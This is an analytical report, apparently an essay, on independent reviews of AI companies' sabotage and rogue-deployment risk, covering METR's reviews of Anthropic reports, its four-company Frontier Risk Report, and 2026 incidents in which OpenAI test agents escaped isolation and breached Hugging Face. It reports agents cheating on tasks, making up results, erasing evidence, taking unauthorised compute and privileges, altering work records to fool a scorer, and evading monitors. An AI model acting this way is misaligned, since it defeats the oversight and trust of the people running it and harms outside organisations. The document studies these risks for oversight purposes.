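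Anthropic judged sabotage risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible" without adding up probabilities for the nine pathways. It says it doesn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise estimate, and can't confidently rank them by expected harm. Its judgement relies on the model's limited abilities, apparently harmless aims and similarity to earlier models, as well as on imperfect monitoring, and it warns that weakening any one of these could raise the risk substantially. Anthropic relies on the same few facts for most of the pathways, so an error about one fact could lead it to underestimate the risk from several of them.

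Anthropic is less clear about whether nine pathways are enough. It first calls them "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance overall. Near the end, it declines to argue that the list is sufficient and instead makes what it calls a narrower claim, that its evidence can be used to argue against any severe sabotage pathway. This claim is hardly narrower, because it covers pathways that nobody has written down. It would be convincing if every severe pathway required either complex hidden work or persistent aims, but the leak pathway requires neither.

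The exercise did help Anthropic find improvements. For example, the company estimated that monitoring most internal use with a system that could stop an agent might reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten.

### What METR learned by asking

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) draws on much non-public information. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from its tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model was below the next autonomy threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked it to confirm or reject each one.

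One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing about scheming, deception or cheating in its reasoning. Anthropic's monitors and tests depend partly on reading that reasoning, and a model punished in training for writing down a bad intention may learn to keep the intention and stop writing about it.

Anthropic initially replied that there had been negligible training pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's staff had not established this until METR asked, which is strong evidence for the value of inside access. Barrett and colleagues could not have discovered a similar fact about Gemini from published documents.

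METR's other checks were more limited. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist, but it had spoken to only one when it finished the review. That person's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor.

The review went through several drafts as Anthropic corrected and clarified its report. An early draft contained six significant and 17 minor objections, while the final one contains three significant and nine minor. METR agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk and that the overall risk of sabotage was very low.

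METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about reasoning that a model does not write down. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would need to plan its deception, and that Opus 4 could not do this well without writing the plan out. METR replied that some of this thinking might be "instinctual". A model may not need to write anything to recognise a test, or to avoid mentioning an aim that its developer would dislike.

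Training could teach this habit directly. Developers penalise a model when they catch it cheating, so a model that cheats without mentioning it may score better than one that cheats openly. To check for this, Anthropic had compared two rates: how often a monitor flagged cheating when it read everything, and how often it did when it read only the model's reasoning and comments. The two rates fell together. Anthropic expected the second to fall faster if the model was learning to hide its cheating, but METR didn't think it was clear that this would happen.

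METR's objection also applies to Anthropic's tests of the model's aims, which would be unreliable if the model could recognise them without showing it. METR still considered serious sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited, but that reason would weaken as models became more capable.

### The Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR a new sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It covers eight of the previous report's nine pathways, leaving out leaks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on the version of 11 February, lists the eight but doesn't mention the omission. Anthropic may have decided that leaks were too far from catastrophe to belong in the report, which would be defensible. But Anthropic had called leaks its least well mitigated pathway, so it ought to explain why they no longer need an analysis.

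Anthropic also changed its general claims, and there are now four:

- Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims.
- Its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the model's aims, found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from the assessment.
- Limits on the model's unseen reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

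In 2025, two of the three general claims concerned things the model could not do well. The claim about tens of minutes of independent work is now gone, and the argument relies more on the model having harmless aims. An assessment that finds no dangerous aims is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them, and METR marked itself "Uncertain" on that point.

METR's doubts came partly from misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. The cheating shows that the assessment had gaps, though not that the model had a coherent plan to cause harm. METR thought it plausible that worse behaviour had also gone unnoticed,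 and it expected the model to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios.

Because of these doubts, METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about three pathways: deliberately poor safety research, corrupted training data and influence on governments. In 2025, Anthropic had rated harmless aims as a strong reassurance for the same three. This is an example of the dependence between pathways described earlier, because doubt about one assessment weakened the case against all three.

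In 2025, METR's argument about instinctual reasoning was mostly theoretical. METR's newer, preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring even with their written reasoning turned off, and METR thought Opus 4.6 probably could too.

METR asked more than two dozen questions this time. In its answers, Anthropic privately disclosed that its tests of Opus 4.6's ability to complete a hidden side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published results suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. That seems right, since an error that made the model look more dangerous is still evidence about how carefully the company checks its experiments.

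METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. In the pilot report, Anthropic had described automated monitoring of a "large majority" of internal Claude Code use. Either coverage had fallen or the two figures measure different things. The discrepancy matters because monitoring is part of the case against almost every pathway.

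Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's comments. The later edition of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the 3 March version, moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim about training methods. METR had originally objected that Anthropic focused on reinforcement learning as the source of misalignment, although earlier stages of training could also cause it. METR also dropped another significant objection and six minor ones. It didn't change its ratings of the pathways, and it remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide its aims.

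### When the evidence is a staff survey

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to argue that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an AI researcher. None of the 16 participants believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

METR compared this account with the model's system card, a longer public document about its abilities and behaviour, and found that three participants had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. If Anthropic went back only to those five, it could have corrected answers that overrated the model but not answers that underrated it.

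An undisputed result of zero out of 16 would also be weak evidence. Even if Anthropic had chosen the participants at random, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 17% of all its staff holding the opposite view. The survey also measures what people think the model could do, and they may be wrong.

Anthropic also used an internal survey in its broader risk report of February 2026 to argue that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR reviewed the report's section on that risk in May. Besides the miscounted answer mentioned earlier, it criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section also used other internal evidence, including research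 tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which covered full automation of research but not the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before then. For example, a company whose staff still direct all the work could use AI to build more dangerous models faster than it improves its safeguards.

METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It accepted that the risk was very low based on what had happened since the model's release. METR's own tests had found that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields.

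The sabotage review had a similar weakness. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its agreement if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Reviewers don't have this evidence for a model that only the developer's staff use, so the developer's own argument needs to be stronger for such a model than for an equally capable public one.

### The August report and the November assessment

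METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with very different levels of access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was part of its 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The review agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

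They could also compare the public report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up of Anthropic's research at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public version sounded much more certain than the company was. According to Scripps News, METR concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

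METR published its wider assessment on the same day, 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews.

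The benchmark evidence for this is suggestive, but the size of the increase depends on how METR analysed the data. METR's main estimate is the 1.9-fold increase, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

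The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks, where a computer can grade the result. Progress could be slower on the messier work that makes up much of research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused most of it, perhaps 80%.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose 2022 report Phuong and colleagues had cited, read the findings alongside Anthropic's safety policy. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that she thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stands against that policy.

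### How long a risk report stays valid

Anthropic listed changes that would put its pilot report in doubt, rather than giving the report an expiry date. One such change was a new model whose reasoning had improved at least as much as the whole field's did in three months of early 2025.

If progress is twice as fast as it was then, a new model would reach that point in about six weeks. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, it would take about ten weeks, and at 3, one month. These conversions are rough because METR measured performance across many benchmarks, while Anthropic's condition is about reasoning. But even ten weeks is short compared with the time a careful review takes.

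The pilot report was already out of date when it was published. Anthropic finished its main draft on 20 August 2025, and METR completed its review 69 days later. By then Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither model met the report's conditions for coverage.

The delay was longer in 2026, when METR's review of the 15 July models appeared 113 days after that date. At double the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made about seven and a half months' worth of progress in the meantime. It had also finished training at least two more internal models, according to the dates in The Indian Express.

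A list of conditions therefore seems better than a fixed period. The four months Google DeepMind allowed for its safety case would cover twice as much progress if the pace doubled, whereas Anthropic's condition would take effect sooner. But someone has to check every new internal model against the conditions. Anthropic's pilot report allows small-scale use before a full assessment, as long as staff directly oversee any actions with real-world effects.

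A report can also go out of date without a new model. Anthropic's conditions for this include a major government coming to rely heavily on a language model for important decisions and a model working in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does. A reviewer who only follows benchmark scores would miss changes like these.

### Whether METR tested the list

METR used Anthropic's list of pathways. In the pilot review, one row of a table addresses whether nine pathways were enough, by assessing Anthropic's claim that low risk from each pathway indicates low sabotage risk overall. METR agreed with the claim and rated the reasoning and information behind it as sufficient, but did not explain why. It did not publish its own list or describe a search for other pathways.

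Only two of METR's 12 remaining objections concern the pathways. METR asked how Anthropic had judged the complexity of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data, since both might be easy if the company took no precautions. It also pointed out that a model could push a research team in an unhelpful direction, in addition to doing its assigned work badly. That is close to a new pathway, but METR treated it as a minor gap in two existing ones.

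In 2026 METR gave the same ratings to the same claim about eight pathways. METR could be right both times if leaks add very little to the risk of catastrophe. But it seems odd that it approved two different lists as sufficient without mentioning what had changed.

This pattern is what one would expect from anchoring, in which a starting point influences a later judgement too much. A reviewer given nine pathways will naturally ask whether the company is right about each one. Thinking of a tenth is harder, and nothing in the document prompts it. The pattern doesn't prove that METR was anchored. METR may have considered other routes and found none worth mentioning, or concentrated on the general claims because those looked weakest.

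There is also some evidence against anchoring. METR noticed in May that Anthropic had ignored the effects of partly automated research. In its February review, it pointed out that the company had not considered whether misaligned behaviour could spread between copies of the model outside Anthropic and then to those inside. It also noticed that Anthropic had dropped the pilot report's condition about other AI developers using Claude on a large scale. However, METR found these omissions while checking particular arguments and did not search systematically for missing pathways.

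Anthropic could reduce this problem by describing its systems to reviewers before showing them its list. METR recommended in February 2026 that the company broadly analyse how its staff use AI, what opportunities for sabotage this creates, and how often models show early signs of it. That analysis would give reviewers much of the description they need. Writing their own lists from it would take extra time, but probably only a small part of an 11-week investigation.

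## An outside assessment of four companies: METR's Frontier Risk Report

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports, it worked from the company's list of pathways. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR chose its own single pathway, rogue deployment, and examined it at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment can exist inside the company. For example, a coding agent that secretly started a second copy of itself on its developer's computers would have created a very small one.

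METR had been planning an assessment like this for several months. Its *November 2025 progress report* described a new programme to regularly assess whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control.

The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then published a single report on all four in May.

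METR calls the exercise "entity-based", meaning it assesses a company and whatever models the company is using at the time. This suits internal deployment better than a pre-release review of one model, because staff may have relied on that model for months before its release. If METR repeats the exercise regularly, it will also cover models that are never released to the public, though it could miss a lot between rounds.

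### Means, motive and opportunity

METR condensed its evidence into six key facts and grouped them under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation. Means covers the harmful actions agents could take, motive covers whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. A deliberate rogue deployment needs all three, so a fault tree would join them with an AND gate, and a company could prevent such a deployment by removing any one of them.

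Google DeepMind's argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost entirely about means, since stealth and situational awareness are abilities. METR's framework also allows for a capable model that has no motive to act, and for a fairly weak model that succeeds because nobody is monitoring it. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours makes a similar point in *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Tests of a model by itself don't measure opportunity, which depends on the company's security.

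The frame closely resembles the likelihood formula in Wisakanto and colleagues' method, but METR doesn't multiply probabilities. Anyone who did would have to account for how the conditions affect each other, because an agent needs much less skill where monitoring is poor.

The conditions can also overlap inside the monitor. According to 80,000 Hours, AI companies all use their own models to monitor their models, so a misaligned model might be responsible for reporting itself. A company can test for this by giving the monitor made-up examples of misbehaviour and checking whether it flags them. Companies mostly weren't doing this on a large scale in May, because they didn't yet think collusion was a problem.

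### What the agents could do

To start a small rogue deployment, an agent must obtain some computing power, set up machines to run agents, and keep the person it works for from casually noticing. 80,000 Hours reports that METR thought internal agents at all four companies could do this, using roughly as much computing power as that person could access. At Anthropic, an unmonitored setup might have been large enough to run about one copy of an existing frontier model.

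METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to measure the agents' abilities. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. One of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code.

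The same agents were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four runs.

METR's explanation is that agents do well when they can "hill-climb", making many small attempts and keeping whatever helps, and badly when this is difficult or risky. Hiding from a monitor is risky because one failed attempt may alert the company. When agents tried to hide in tests, they gave incoherent justifications and disguised commands in ways that made the commands more conspicuous.

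METR's most direct test of this weakness came from its researcher David Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude. He assembled 16 effective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring and 16 ineffective ones. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. Inventing a good strategy is presumably harder than recognising one, so this is fairly strong evidence of poor judgement.

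The test is small, however. If a model judged each of the 32 strategies once and got half of them right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 66% (the 95% confidence interval). The strategies also concern only one company's monitors, and a model might do better or worse against another's.

### Why an agent might try

Most of METR's evidence about motive concerns how agents behaved on hard tasks. They routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. This is more ordinary than the plan to escape human control that the word "motive" suggests.

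METR documented 44 such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra privileges, made up results or tried to hide what they had done. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes one in which an internal OpenAI model was told to use a particular piece of software, but did the task another way and added code to erase the evidence.

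METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at a sufficiently hard version of one programming task. Companies report much lower rates in their own documents. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to task difficulty, since cheating becomes this common only when a task is very hard or impossible. Even on such tasks, the rate can vary a lot between models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the model before it.

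In the incident closest to a rogue deployment, Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It reasoned that the scoring program checked only the outputs, searched online for someone offering a free AI model, and used that model instead. This did little harm, but the agent had gone outside its instructions to get computing resources for its task. Agents often work with limited computing budgets, and 80,000 Hours considers this the main reason an agent might have started a rogue deployment in mid-2026.

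The 44 incidents show that this behaviour occurs at several developers, but not how often it occurs in everyday work. METR collected them from public documents such as system cards, private company reports, and cases of cheating in its own tests. A company that looks harder for misbehaviour and reports it more openly will supply more incidents.

METR also reports that it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment or to benchmarks that try to measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

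This evidence fits a small, temporary rogue deployment much better than a lasting one. An agent that takes extra computing power to finish a task has little obvious reason to keep it afterwards, let alone to hide from investigators for weeks. METR rules out highly robust deployments because the agents lacked the means, but it also seems to have little evidence of a motive.

### Whether the safeguards would stop it

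The companies' monitors had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour. But the monitors varied in quality, and METR found that an attacker could disable or fool them.

Rein did this at Anthropic with modest effort, but he could plan in private, which gave him an important advantage over a model. METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming. Models have to do much of that planning in writing, where a monitor can read it, so METR considered it very hard for the models of the time to do what he did.

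Information about the models' architecture gave METR good evidence that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of reasoning, where each step depends on the last, without writing them down. This evidence is stronger than a poor test result, because a model could do badly on a test to hide an ability but can't change its own architecture. This limit on unwritten reasoning is consistent with METR's earlier finding that some models could sometimes evade monitoring with their written reasoning turned off, because simple evasion may need few steps.

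The evidence that the reasoning was honest is weaker. METR tested how misleading the reasoning could be, and the companies said they had not intentionally trained it to look legible. Training might still have affected it unintentionally. In 2025, Anthropic corrected its first answer to a similar question after METR asked for details.

Rein did not think Anthropic's monitoring was highly likely to catch any particular rogue action by a deeply misaligned Claude. He still expected the company to catch such a model within days, or weeks at most, because the model would need to take many actions to achieve anything significant. He thought it might plant some weaknesses in the meantime, but that the company would find and reverse most of them. Within a day, Anthropic fixed one of the problems Rein had discovered, though he suspected that several more basic ones remained.

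Permissions matter as much as monitoring. Agents usually inherit the access of the employee who runs them, and staff often let them work without asking for approval. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI each require two people to approve access to model weights. In May, Google DeepMind had plans for a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta. Requiring two approvals makes it harder for a model to copy itself to an outside server, but it does less to stop an agent from setting up unmonitored work on computers its user can already reach.

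Only Anthropic had a METR researcher attack its monitoring from the inside. For the other three companies, METR relied on their own descriptions of their monitoring. The evidence about opportunity is therefore much deeper for Anthropic than for the others. The weaknesses found at Anthropic don't show that its monitoring was the worst, since nobody had looked for similar ones in the same way at the other companies.

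### Why robustness decides the matter

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. A robust deployment survives the company's efforts to find and stop it. METR thought agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

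A simple yes or no would have been misleading because METR's definition of a rogue deployment covers both one extra copy that runs for an afternoon and thousands of copies that resist removal for months. The definition also doesn't include any harm. A rogue deployment is an event partway along a risk pathway, and whether the pathway continues to severe harm depends largely on how long the agents keep running and how much they can control.

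The deployment is difficult to sustain because the agents have to keep people from noticing many kinds of evidence at once, such as an odd bill, an unexplained computing job or unusual network traffic. Once an investigation began, a single discrepancy between the records and an innocent explanation could expose the deployment.

How long a deployment persists depends heavily on its stealth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company has a 10% chance of discovering a deployment on any given day, independent of other days. The chance that the deployment lasts 30 days is then 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the daily chance of discovery falls to 1%, the chance of lasting 30 days rises to about 74%.

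This helps explain why METR could be fairly confident about March and still expect robustness to increase substantially within months. The first calculation may also be too reassuring, because days are unlikely to be independent. A deployment that survives its first week is probably somewhere nobody checks.

METR's conclusion also depends on how the company responds, because an active investigation can't expose anything until somebody decides to start one. In July's Hugging Face incident, at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder.

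### Routes that the assessment leaves open

METR's conclusion covers only agents that run without human knowledge or permission, so it leaves out a model that indirectly undermines human control while doing work its developer has assigned. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how a model could do this by altering some figures, hiding inconvenient results or steering researchers towards dead ends.

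Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists rogue deployment and the poisoning of a successor model as separate examples of severe risk inside a company. Anthropic's 2025 report also separates them. Only two of its nine pathways are rogue deployments, one with a copy running on an outside server and the other with an unmonitored copy on Anthropic's own computers.

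Two of Barrett and colleagues' four routes could include a rogue deployment: direct action by a misaligned model, and harm that begins with an employee's mistake. On the second route, this applies mainly to the scenario where an agent leaves a badly isolated test and sets itself up elsewhere. The cloud outage scenario on the same route doesn't need a rogue deployment, and neither do the other two routes, over-reliance on AI and the deliberate weakening of safeguards.

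METR's reassurance about robustness doesn't apply to these other routes. A company can end a rogue deployment by finding the agents and shutting them down. But if a model has planted a flaw in the software that monitors its successors, shutting down the model leaves the flaw in place. The risk then depends on whether anyone finds the flaw before a later model can exploit it.

The frame of means, motive and opportunity also fits some routes badly, because it describes the conditions for a deliberate act. Over-reliance and honest mistakes can lead to harm without any motive. An analyst who applied the frame to the cloud outage would find no motive and might wrongly rule out the route.

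Much of METR's evidence is still useful for these routes. Its findings about broad permissions and patchy monitoring also apply to sabotage of assigned work. The incidents in which agents made up results are relevant too, because an agent that invents a result to finish a task can corrupt research without any wider plan.

METR studied one route in depth, whereas Barrett and colleagues examined four but couldn't tell whether any of them was open at Google. METR could read the models' raw reasoning, ask about the monitors and, at one company, attack them. This let it put a bound on how robust a rogue deployment could be, without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. But an executive who treated that bound as an assessment of internal AI use in general would overlook most of the routes that Anthropic had identified in its own models.

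### The limits METR describes

The public report did not need the companies' approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits after they commented. Anthropic had the power to veto or redact a later review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but did neither.

METR nevertheless writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and the companies with the worst findings would have had the strongest reason to do so. Readers therefore can't tell from the list of participants whether another company withdrew, and the four that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole.

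The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR admits it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is reasonable, but it would bias the report if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard, and readers can't check whether it did.

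METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier for rivals to take part, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a particular company's safeguards are good enough, because "variable quality" could describe four fairly similar systems or three good ones and one very bad one.

METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits. The pressures it describes seem more likely to have softened details about individual companies than to have reversed the main finding, because few companies would choose to publicise that their own agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment.

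Ajeya Cotra, who led the project with her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk, has since argued in a personal capacity for a stricter standard of openness (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She says outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence about loss of control. She thinks companies' claims are too imprecise to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too.

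The Frontier Risk Report does well on producing evidence, because METR picked a hypothesis and looked for ways to test it. It does less well on openness where the companies removed supporting details. This kind of work fits quite well with checking a structured safety case, although Cotra presents it as an alternative. A risk pathway is a hypothesis that an investigator can test, and the result can count for or against a developer's claim.

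### The planned repeat

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. 80,000 Hours said METR could repeat the method every six months with any willing companies. METR does not appear to have published a second assessment of the four companies by 20 November.

METR has published narrower work in the meantime. Its assessment of 5 November covers only how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports on METR's tests of public models and concludes that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

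Both trends weaken the March conclusion, because METR ruled out highly robust deployments after it judged that agents lacked the means. If agents are improving quickly, they may now have the means, and if the tests are becoming less informative, it will be harder to tell when they do. Tests of public models also can't show what newer internal models can do or whether the companies have fixed the gaps in their monitoring.

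Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This puts METR in a better position to learn whether monitoring has improved at Anthropic, but not at Google, Meta or OpenAI.

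## AI agent incidents in 2026 as a check on the routes

When METR finished its assessment of the four companies in March 2026, the most serious routes to harm were mainly hypothetical. By the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Reviewers can now compare their lists of routes with real events and check whether anyone had described these routes beforehand.

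### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure what the models could do, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

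Many of the tasks may have been impossible. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages on an internal service that OpenAI had provided only for installing software, and they used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

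Once online, the agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials in public places. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, did some of it.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

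OpenAI says the hundreds of agents that attacked a real company were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get past a check for cheating. The agents had already found a way to produce answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they expected it to also review the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

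### Warnings that did not stop the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating through the service. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

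On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. OpenAI did not connect its own models with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

OpenAI's own account suggests that some staff realised part of what the agents were doing, but that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This differs from the Indian Express report, which says the agents did all this for two months "without anyone realizing". Carlucci and colleagues had imagined a stop order that comes too late, but in this case the staff who could have recommended one had a fair idea of what the agents were doing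 and decided not to.

### Which route the attack followed

The attack began in a badly isolated test, one of Barrett and colleagues' examples of how an employee's mistake could cause harm. In their example, the test environment has unrestricted internet access. OpenAI had blocked direct access, but its agents broke through.

This makes the attack partly a case of direct action by a misaligned model. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, and Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised the attack as outside their task but joined anyway. At least one agent called the activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to a passage from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quoted on LessWrong. The misalignment was narrow, though, since both investigations trace the attack to the agents' efforts to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own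 analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents needed very little stealth. They crashed a service and set off alerts, but kept going because nobody stopped them. Some tried to hide their cheating by altering the records of their work, though OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool people as well as the scorer. It is unclear how well the alterations worked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found small, successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Both can be true only if those transcripts differ from the monitors' logs.

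Situational awareness mattered more. The agents worked out that others were running alongside them and guessed where someone might have published material about their test. With less awareness, they might never have got out. However, they were mistaken about the scorer, which helped to cause the attack, and more aware agents might have seen no reason to attack.

The safeguards that clearly failed were the isolation of the test and the procedure for stopping it. The isolation depended on another company's software, which had flaws that neither company knew about.

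The harm that OpenAI describes is far below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Safeguards are only part of the reason, because agents trying to do damage would have been in a good position to do it. The agents had administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's servers, and they changed a private code repository, though the change never reached users.

The next events inside OpenAI resemble a small precursor pathway. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access. They may then have exposed part of OpenAI's research systems to the internet. Barrett and colleagues expected a later model to take months or years to exploit a weakness left by an earlier one, but here it took days. The earlier agents also did not need to plan for a successor.

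### Anthropic's three breaches

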